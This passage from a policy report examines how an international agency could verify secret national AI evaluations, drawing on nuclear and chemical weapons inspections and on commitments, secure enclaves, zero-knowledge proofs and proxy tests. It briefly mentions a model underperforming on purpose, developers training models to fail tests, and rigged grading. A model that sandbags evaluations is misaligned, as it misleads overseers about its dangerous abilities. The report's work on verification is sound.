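This is much better than relying on one government, but it has weaknesses. The IAEA was asking the accuser about forensic tests the accuser had done itself. A skilled forger would keep the names and dates consistent. The "more than ten member states" may not be ten independent sources, because allies share intelligence and may all have received the same report from one of them, as happened with the Niger papers.

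The IAEA acknowledged that in 2008 it could not demonstrate to Iran that the uranium project and the missile project were connected. It said it had since seen documents that established the link. Iran therefore first had to answer the accusation when the IAEA could not yet demonstrate a central part of it.

In 2015 Iran agreed to meetings and visits as part of the diplomacy around its nuclear deal with six world powers. The IAEA reported the results that December in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

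| What the IAEA believed in 2011 | How it checked | What it concluded by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops made parts for the new missile payload | Visited two workshops and watched videos of all three | The workshops matched the documents |
| Iran had a chamber for explosive tests at its Parchin military base | Visited the building, analysed samples and bought satellite images | The chamber was not there, but the evidence did not support Iran's explanation of the building |
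| Iran carried out a large explosives experiment "in the region of" Marivan | Reassessed its information | The experiment took place at a location called Marivan |
| Nearly 20 kg of uranium was missing from a laboratory's stock | Re-evaluated the laboratory's records | The discrepancy was within the uncertainty of the measurements |
| Iran was working on a process to make green salt | Reviewed the design | The process was flawed and worse than what Iran had in its declared programme |

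The workshops are the clearest success. The secret documents described specific buildings and their capabilities, and inspectors could go and see whether they existed. Finding them did not prove that Iran had meant the payload to be nuclear, but it made it harder to believe that someone had invented all the documents.

Inspectors asked for access to the main building at Parchin in February 2012 but got in too late. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, demolishing five others and scraping the ground. When ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, visited in September 2015, he found signs of recent refurbishment and no chamber. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for explosives, but samples showed no trace of such chemicals. Iranian staff had taken the samples under IAEA monitoring, which critics thought absurd, but the IAEA said it had kept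 enough control to be sure the samples were authentic.

In several other areas, such as the system for detonating the payload, the IAEA had learned nothing new since 2011, so its assessment of them still depended on the original documents.

In a 2011 report, the IAEA warned that some of Iran's work relevant to a nuclear weapon might still be going on. Its final assessment concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work of this kind until the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. The IAEA found no credible signs of weapon-related work after 2009, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The Board then adopted a resolution on the assessment (World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*). Iran replied formally to both reports, and the IAEA circulated the replies to all members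 in the *Communication dated 8 December 2011 received from the Permanent Mission* (2011) and the *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016).

Another tip led to stronger evidence. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear store, after Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive. Iran said the warehouse was a carpet-cleaning plant. IAEA inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, which Iran never credibly explained. Governments that distrusted Israel could still accept the finding, because the particles came from the IAEA's own samples.

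### What the inspectors keep confidential

The IAEA's confidentiality rules mainly protect the countries it inspects. Its standard safeguards agreement forbids it to pass on what it learns, except that it may give certain information to the Board and to staff who need it. On intelligence that members hold about other countries, its Statute says only that they should provide what they judge helpful. Members can therefore decide what to send and set conditions on its use, such as the ban on giving Iran copies.

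Secrecy has not prevented the IAEA from publishing detailed conclusions. It issued its Iran reports of 2008, 2011 and 2015 for official use only, but its Board made each one public within two weeks. Readers could see which claims the IAEA had checked and which it had taken from a member state without checking.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a more elaborate system with three levels of classification: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Staff may see a file only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A special commission can hear disputes between members over breaches of confidentiality.

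In 2018, the OPCW checked a secret British finding. Scientists at Porton Down, a British military laboratory, had identified the nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check the identification. OPCW inspectors took their own blood and environmental samples, guarded them on the way to independent laboratories, and confirmed the British result within weeks. The public summary left out the chemical's name and structure, which member governments, including Russia's, could read in the full classified report.

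Russia rejected the outcome. Its foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ, and the OPCW replied that it had put a related substance in a control sample to test the laboratory. Russia had the full report, so the dispute was at least about specific measurements. The OPCW confirmed only what the poison was, so Britain's case that Russia was responsible still relied on British intelligence and police work.

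Confidentiality can also hide disagreement among inspectors. After an alleged chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, someone leaked an internal OPCW engineering assessment that questioned whether gas cylinders had fallen from the air. The OPCW had left that view out of its final report. An inquiry accused two former inspectors of breaching confidentiality, and the director general said their conclusions rested on incomplete information. Critics accused him of suppressing dissent. Later OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders, but the leak had already done a lot of damage.

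### National evidence in the test ban treaty

States have sometimes agreed in advance on how inspectors may use secret evidence. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would allow a member to request an inspection of the site of a suspected nuclear explosion. Under Article IV, the request could be based on data from the treaty's own network of sensors, technical information from "national technical means of verification" (a state's own tools for watching others, chiefly satellites and sensors), or both.

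The wording leaves out reports from spies and requires the state to have gathered its information consistently with international law. These limits mattered to China, which declared when it signed that it opposed the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty. A state with a secret informant could still use the informant's tip to decide where to point a satellite, and then submit the picture.

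Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, national evidence would serve only to start an inspection. The treaty's Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. A state requesting a challenge inspection could therefore keep more of its evidence secret, because it would not have to win a majority. No state has ever requested one.

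### Why a pointer needs less trust

Suppose a government reports a secret uranium laboratory. An ally gives the report a 50% chance of being right, and a rival gives it 10%. Inspectors visit and take samples, which would show uranium 80% of the time if the laboratory existed and 1% of the time if it did not.

| Result | Ally's estimate | Rival's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | 50% | 10% |
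| Uranium found | 99% | 90% |
| Nothing found | 17% | 2% |

Whatever the inspectors find, the ally's and the rival's estimates end up closer together, even though the two disagree as much as before about the informant's honesty. If the government offered its report as proof, there would be no visit and the estimates would stay at 50% for the ally and 10% for the rival.

A visit prompted by a government's tip works only if inspectors can get in before anyone has cleaned up the site, and if the accused country trusts them not to spy. Governments also choose which tips to send. An agency that inspected only where intelligence services told it to would mostly inspect those services' enemies, and its findings could all be true yet give a badly distorted picture overall. The IAEA reduces this problem by also carrying out routine inspections that nobody has to request.

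### A fresh test as a site visit

For an AI model, the equivalent of a site visit is a fresh test on the same model. A national institute could advise the agency to check whether the model can break into power companies' networks, without sharing its own questions, practice network or scores. The agency could then build its own practice network, as AISI did for The Last Ones, test the model on it and report the result. If the model got in, members would not need to trust the institute's secret result.

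Testing an AI model is in some ways easier than inspecting a building. A developer can make exact copies of a model, so testers from rival countries could each run the same test instead of sharing one visit. Testing a commercial model also need not take them near a military base. If the developer lets anyone download the model, as with Kimi K3, the agency could keep a copy that nobody could alter.

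A closed model is more like Parchin, because its developer could change the model or its safeguards after the warning, and the agency might then test something different from what alarmed the institute. Developers often have good reason to make such changes, since the institute wants dangerous models fixed. But if the agency had to judge a past breach, it would need the developer to preserve the version that alarmed the institute.

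How well the comparison holds also depends on the type of risk:

- **Cyber.** The agency can see for itself whether a model has broken into a practice network. This is the closest match to finding uranium in a sample.
- **Biology.** The agency could hire specialists to write questions and grade replies, but a laboratory study of how much a model helps beginners could take months. Many models would have successors by then.
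- **Nuclear weapon design.** The agency could put questions to the model but would have nobody who was allowed to explain whether the answers were right. A pointer would be of little use to inspectors who could not recognise what they had found.

A failed test would not refute the original warning. If a model really succeeded in 30% of attempts, ten attempts by equally skilled testers would all fail only about 3% of the time. If the agency's poorer prompts and tools cut the success rate to 15%, all ten would fail about 20% of the time. Inspectors who find no uranium face a similar problem, but they know how sensitive their instruments are, whereas AI testers seldom know how much of a model's ability their elicitation has missed.

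The institute could improve the agency's chances of confirming the result by explaining how it got it, although the method may be what it most wants to hide. With the suspected Claude Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, an agency could have checked Anthropic's claim that other models could find the same flaws. The institute would have to choose between a vague pointer, which might not help the agency, and a precise one, which could leak.

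UNSCOM's history shows why an agency should be careful about who does its testing. A government that lent the agency a tester could tell him to copy the model's internal parameters, which would be far more valuable to that government than the test result. As a precaution, the agency could leave the model on the developer's servers and have the developer's staff run its questions while its testers watched, much as Iranian staff took the samples at Parchin. The agency would then need a way to check that the staff were running the right model.

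The agency would also need a right to test. North Korea and Iran had signed agreements that gave the IAEA access, so their refusals had consequences even when inspectors never saw the site. No AI developer or government has accepted a similar duty to give an international agency access. A developer that turned the agency's testers away today would break no agreement, and the agency would have only the secret report it had been trying to check.

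## Ways to check or replace a result the agency cannot read

Suppose a national institute asks a model 200 secret questions, having decided to raise the alarm if it gets at least 50 right. The institute reports 49 correct answers, one short of the threshold, but an international agency can't check this because it can't see the questions, replies or grades. Scientists and diplomats have worked for decades on a similar problem, how to inspect a nuclear warhead without learning its design. More recently, computer scientists have tried to prove test results without revealing the test or the model. The agency could also run an open test that tends to give the same result as the secret one.

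### A panel of cleared experts

The agency could ask the institute's government to let a few outsiders read the full record. This would take four steps:

1. The agency lists specialists from several member states, and the institute's government strikes out anyone it will not admit.
2. The specialists' own governments vouch for their clearances, under security agreements like those that allies already have.
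3. About five panellists go to the institute's building, read the record, question the testers and leave their notes behind.
4. They report one of a few sentences agreed in advance, such as "the record supports the verdict", "the record does not support the verdict" or "we did not see enough to judge".

The parties need to agree on the sentences beforehand because of originator control. A government that could approve the report after reading it could selectively block unwelcome sentences.

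A panel can judge things that no technical device can, such as whether the 200 questions are relevant to making a weapon, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability, and whether the graders understood the replies. It could also make a government much more credible. In the earlier example, where there was a 30% chance that the government would always give a reassuring verdict, a "not crossed" verdict left a 9% risk that the model was dangerous. If a panel caught four in five false verdicts, its endorsement would reduce that risk to about 4%, close to the 3% for an honest government.

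But the panellists can read only what the institute gives them. If testers ran the test three times and filed only the most convenient result, the record might still look sound. The institute's government also has to assume that anything panellists read will reach their own governments, so it will prefer panellists from allied countries, and their word does little to convince its rivals.

After the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in 2010, South Korea invited experts from Australia, Britain, Sweden and the United States to join the investigation. Of the four countries, only Sweden was not a military ally of South Korea or the United States, but it had no members on the separate task force that handled the intelligence on North Korean submarines. China and Russia never endorsed the conclusion that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship.

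A panel would be hardest to arrange for an AI evaluation about nuclear weapons, because American law would limit its members to Americans and citizens of a few close nuclear allies. Thomas Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping other states acquire nuclear weapons logically extends to international bodies such as the IAEA, where he worked. No government seems to have let a mixed panel read a classified AI evaluation on any subject.

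### Commitments and random samples

An institute can also make its record hard to alter by publishing a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that later proves a hidden file was not changed. To produce one, the institute runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

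Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a scheme for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of the country's nuclear sites at the start of talks, but North Korea feared it would serve as a list of targets. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the full list at once and reveal the sites one by one. The list has an entry for each of 151,200 points on a grid of the country, including points where there is nothing. A computer hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results together in pairs until a single string is left. That string commits North Korea to the whole list. To reveal one site, officials would show its entry and the 18 hashes that connect it to the final string. The Americans would learn nothing about the other sites from these hashes.

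An institute could treat its test in the same way:

1. The agency sends the institute a random number to include in the file. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the commitment must be more recent than the number.
2. Before receiving the model, the institute publishes a commitment to the questions, the reference answers, the grading rules and the threshold.
3. It runs the test and publishes a second commitment to the transcripts and grades.
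4. The agency picks entries at random, and cleared panellists read those entries in full.

The institute must also add its own secret random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could guess an entry with few possible values by hashing each one and seeing which result matched the published string. The threshold of a 200-question test has only 201 possible values, so this would take less than a second. A grade of "right" or "wrong" would be even easier to guess. If the institute adds 256 random bits, a guesser would have to try about 10⁷⁷ combinations for each possible value. The agency's random number cannot replace the secret value, because the agency knows it. Each entry needs a different secret value, because opening an entry reveals that value and would let readers guess any others that used it.

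If 10% of the entries are faulty, a random sample of 22 has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of including at least one faulty entry. If only 1% of a large file is faulty, the panel needs about 230 entries for the same chance.

Random samples are less useful when the verdict is close. Suppose the model in the opening example really got 54 answers right, and an official changed five grades to bring it down to 49. A sample of 22 from all 200 answers would include at least one of the five only about 45% of the time. The panel would do better to sample only the 151 answers marked wrong, since an official who wanted to clear the model would have had no reason to alter the others. A sample of 22 from those would include a changed grade about 55% of the time, and a sample of 55 would do so 90% of the time. But 55 answers is more than a quarter of the secret test, so sampling would then have little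 advantage over showing the panel everything.

The agency also has to make the selection itself. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea would rather choose the order of inspections, perhaps starting with sites outsiders already know about. They point out that random choices would give the Americans more confidence. An institute would also prefer to make the selection itself.

A commitment proves that a file has not changed since the institute published the string, but not that its contents were true. An institute could invent a transcript and commit to it, or test the model privately and commit only to questions the model had already failed. The agency can reduce the second risk by insisting on a commitment before the institute has access to the model, although it would have to trust the developer about when access began.

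Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state publish commitments at regular intervals, each signed and including a hash of the one before, so that it cannot later rewrite its history. If an institute had to keep using its committed threshold until it published a new one, the agency would at least know when the threshold had changed. If the agency heard of a test that was missing from the institute's reports, it could ask the institute to prove whether the record included the test.

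Rival states may not trust the same hash function, but they can combine two functions so that the result is secure as long as either of them is. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype warhead-tracking system that combines functions this way, including GOST, a Russian standard. The researchers tested it in a simulation. An international agency would need a version for many signatories, which they left to future work. No state seems to have used either scheme in a treaty.

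### Devices that answer only yes or no

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed yes or no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, and Shea ran the IAEA's office for it. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from nuclear weapons without learning anything about the weapons' design. Detectors would measure gamma rays and neutrons from a closed container, and the device would answer three questions:

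- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

The inspectors would see whether the container passed, but not the measurements. The negotiators also considered having the IAEA confirm that an object was a real warhead or part of one. They decided against it because it posed greater security risks and a reference warhead would be difficult to authenticate. A pass would therefore have meant only that a container held a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

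By November 2001, Russia and the United States were close to accepting a model agreement. New administrations in both countries then ended the work and called it a success, as Shea later recalled. Scientists later built a prototype of the device and demonstrated it in 2009.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007 and built a fairly simple and cheap information barrier. The UK government describes two exercises with an imaginary warhead. In December 2008 the teams visited the facilities and negotiated what the inspectors could see, and in June 2009 they rehearsed inspecting the warhead's dismantlement. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the country that owned the warhead, so the British inspectors could not give away real secrets. The two governments presented further research in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation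 Treaty. The project showed that a state without nuclear weapons can help build the information barrier, which gives that state better grounds to trust the barrier's answers.

But both sides have to trust the box. The owner of the warhead worries that it secretly stores measurements, while the inspector worries that it has been rigged to give a passing result. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems more complicated and harder to authenticate. They proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret measurements, and developed it in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In a zero-knowledge proof, one side convinces the other that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

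The method uses detectors in which passing neutrons create bubbles. Suppose a beam produces 1,200 bubbles in a detector when nothing is in the way, and 700 when a genuine warhead blocks part of it. The owner secretly preloads the detector with 500 bubbles. When the inspectors test another genuine warhead, the beam adds 700, and the detector shows 1,200, the same total as a detector with no preload and no warhead in the way. The inspectors learn that the warhead matches but nothing about its shape. A fake that let more neutrons through might bring the total to 1,400.

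A dishonest owner could preload the detectors so that a fake warhead would pass. The owner therefore has to prepare several supposedly identical sets, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the warhead being tested and which on a reference warhead they already accept as genuine. If there are two sets and one is rigged, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will use the rigged set on the reference warhead and expose the trick. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

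Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. They put the cubes under a hood, in front of a row of seven detectors. A matching set of cubes gave the expected flat result. They then tested four fakes by reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube, removing a steel cube, and replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one. The first three stood out unmistakably. The last was less clear, because a genuine object would give a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time. For such cases, the researchers recommend repeated tests or a stricter criterion. They used no nuclear material and tested the objects from only one angle.

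Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for American nuclear weapons, reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspectors' last-minute choice but found serious problems. The method shows only that objects match, so without a reference warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, the objects could all be equivalent to an empty container. A failed test also reveals some of the secret preload, and even a slight misalignment could gradually leak information over many tests.

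They also noted that a zero-knowledge proof in cryptography convinces only the person who took part, because anyone else might suspect the two sides of making up the exchange. Arms inspectors need to persuade outsiders, and an AI agency would likewise have to persuade member states whose officials did not take part.

### Running a hidden test on a hidden model

An AI model is software, so a computer can take the place of the sealed box. Many processors now contain a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. This is a protected area with encrypted memory, which even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test a model:

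1. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a statement of what is running, using a key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the tester check the statement. They then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, along with fingerprints of the model and the test. These go into a public log.
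4. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one that took the test.

The last step would also show whether a developer had changed a closed model after a warning or submitted a weaker version for testing.

The prototype ran on Amazon's servers with Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which the researchers compressed to save memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. At that speed, it would take about 20 months to process 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for Claude Mythos Preview. Schnabl and colleagues say the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but their own prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the prototype and $0.12 for the graphics processor, give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure fits a comparison with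 the prototype's own kind of processor running without the enclave.

They expect the extra cost to fall to about five times with graphics processors that have their own enclaves, although in 2025 these could not yet jointly run a model too large for one chip. Compression could also affect the verdict. The compressed small model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test in the enclave, while the full version, with room for longer prompts, scored 58.9% on the graphics processor. On a 200-question test, that difference is 15 correct answers, far more than the single answer that separated the model in the opening example from the threshold.

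Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in this case was Amazon, and American and Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust the same company. They could each run the test on hardware they choose themselves. This would make the result harder to fake, but a flaw in either system could then leak both the test and the model, and researchers have broken into enclaves before. A government that forbids its staff to email a secret question is unlikely to send it to a foreign data centre, even if a chip maker promises that nobody can read it.

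The enclave also has to grade the replies without help, because the method reveals nothing except the result. This works for multiple-choice questions, but much less well for a long answer about weapon design or an attack on a simulated network, where experts need to read what the model did and check whether it cheated.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) produced short mathematical proofs that a model with a given fingerprint had given certain answers. The proofs hide the model's parameters but reveal its general architecture. The language model with the most operations in the experiment had 250,000 parameters, and proving the step that produces a single token took about 46 minutes. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. The Llama model in the enclave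 has 32,000 times as many parameters. Proof systems have become faster since 2024, but proving every step of a long cyber test on a frontier model is still far off.

An agency might not need proof of every step. South and colleagues suggest letting the model answer at once and producing the proofs later, or only for answers that someone challenges. An agency could challenge a random sample, as it would with commitments.

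In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with other people's confidential data. One of its tools, PySyft, lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or getting a copy, according to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says that the two will study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, and gives national security as one possible reason. The announcement contains no results. It also says the methods could measure effects on workers' productivity, so weapons tests may not be the priority. CAISI's publications have been halted, so outsiders may never learn what the project found.

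### Why a valid proof can say nothing about danger

Commitments, sealed devices and secure computing can show that an institute ran the test it said it would run, but not that the test measures danger. South and colleagues write that a proof of a model's score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Suppose an institute wants to clear a model from a favored domestic company. It writes 200 questions about obscure chess openings, calls them a test of weapon design, and publishes a commitment to them. It then runs the test in an enclave and produces a valid proof that the model got 49 right. Every check would succeed without revealing anything about the model's ability to design weapons.

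An honest institute can also produce a misleading score if its questions are out of date, its prompts are poor, or the model underperforms on purpose. A cryptographic proof would accurately record that misleading score.

The agency can get some protection by asking for the same test on models whose abilities it already knows. For a hacking test, these could be GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has publicly rated Critical for cyber capability, and a small model from several years ago. If Astra failed the secret test, or the old model passed, the agency would know that something was wrong. The fingerprints make this easier than it is with warheads, because two runs with the same fingerprint used the same test. Warhead inspectors cannot prove that two preloaded detectors are identical, so they need several rounds of random choices.

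The institute could still cheat if the grading program is secret, for example by including a rule that detects the national champion and lowers its score. The agency should therefore insist on public grading software and let the institute hide only the questions and answers. A test of school mathematics would also separate Astra from an old model, so someone has to read at least some of the questions to confirm that they are about hacking. The comparison also requires a model that everyone accepts as dangerous, and there is none for nuclear weapons.

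### Proxy tests

A proxy test is an unclassified test meant to track the result of a secret one. The institute runs both on the same models and looks for the open score that best separates the models that crossed the secret threshold from those that did not. It then gives the agency the open test and this cut-off, and the agency tests new models itself. Suppose the institute has tried 20 models:

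| Score on the open test | Crossed the secret threshold | Did not cross |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 9 models | 1 model |
| Below 60% | 1 model | 9 models |

If crossing the secret threshold means that a model is dangerous, the open test is as accurate as the institute's own test in the earlier example. A score above the cut-off would again raise a 20% risk to 69%, and a score below it would lower the risk to 3%.

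Twenty models is a small sample, though, and the 95% confidence interval for a detection rate of nine in ten runs from about 55% to almost 100%. The models are also not independent, because many are successive versions from the same few companies, and each version tends to be better than the last at nearly everything. A mathematics exam might therefore have separated these 20 models equally well. But it would fail on a model whose developer had removed dangerous biology from the training data, because that model might still be excellent at mathematics despite being useless to a terrorist. The institute should therefore include models that have similar general ability but differ in the dangerous ability.

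Even a good calibration becomes less accurate with time:

- **Models learn the questions.** Once the test is in circulation, its answers may end up in training data. If this raised the rate of false alarms from 10% to 40%, a high score would mean a 36% risk instead of 69%.
- **Developers train against the test.** A company that wants a low score can teach its model to refuse or fail questions of this kind without removing the underlying ability. If the test then detected only half of dangerous models, a low score would leave a 12% risk instead of 3%.
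- **Scores reach the ceiling.** When every new model gets 95%, a cut-off of 60% no longer separates them.
- **The secret test changes.** The institute may add new tasks or move its threshold, and the old cut-off will then predict a verdict that the institute no longer gives.

The agency could keep the questions private and replace them regularly, but it could not measure the decay because it does not see the secret results. The institute would have to keep running both tests and report how often they agreed. If agreement had fallen from 90% to 60%, ten new frontier models would produce at least three disagreements about 83% of the time, compared with 7% if nothing had changed. But by the time the institute had tested that many models, the agency might have been using a bad cut-off for months.

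Open proxies already exist. In 2024 academics and consultants released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are related to dangerous knowledge but meant to be safe to publish. DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, might be a better candidate because its questions are private and even the best models are far from a perfect score. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of either with a classified test.

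The comparison could be sensitive, because a table of named models would reveal clues about the secret test, as repeated scores would. The institute might release only the cut-off and the error rates. For weapon design, the Energy Department would have to decide whether even these revealed Restricted Data.

The agency would also have to trust the calibration, and a dishonest institute could choose a cut-off that its own country's models would not reach. A cleared panel could guard against this by checking the secret results for the 20 models. One visit would support tests of many new models, whereas a panel that reviewed each secret verdict would have to return for every release. But the panel should also look at some of the secret questions, because a proxy calibrated against a bad test will be bad too.

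### How the methods compare

| Method | What it reveals | Whom the agency must trust | What the agency can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared panel | Everything to the panel, one sentence to others | The panellists, and the institute to show them the whole record | Experts think that the evidence supports the verdict, or that it does not |
| Commitment and random sample | Fingerprints to everyone, sampled entries to the panel | The panellists, and the testers who made the transcripts | Nobody changed the file afterwards, and widespread false grading is unlikely |
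| Information barrier | A yes or no | The builders of the device | The object has the agreed properties |
| Zero-knowledge comparison of objects | A match, or part of the secret if the test fails | Whoever vouches for the reference object | Two objects are the same |
| Secure hardware | A score, with fingerprints of the model and test | The chip maker | This model got this score on this test |
| Cryptographic proof | A score, with fingerprints and the model's general architecture | The mathematics and the software | This model got this score on this test |
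| Proxy test | The open test and its cut-off | The institute that calibrated it | The model would probably cross the secret threshold, or probably would not |

Commitments are by far the easiest of these methods to set up. The NSA could publish a fingerprint of its secret cyber threshold tomorrow, without a treaty, a foreign partner or new equipment, and the fingerprint would reveal nothing about the threshold. Nobody would have to check the threshold against it until a dispute arose, perhaps years later, over whether officials had changed the threshold to let a particular model through. The NSA would have to publish the fingerprint before the dispute began, because it cannot be backdated.
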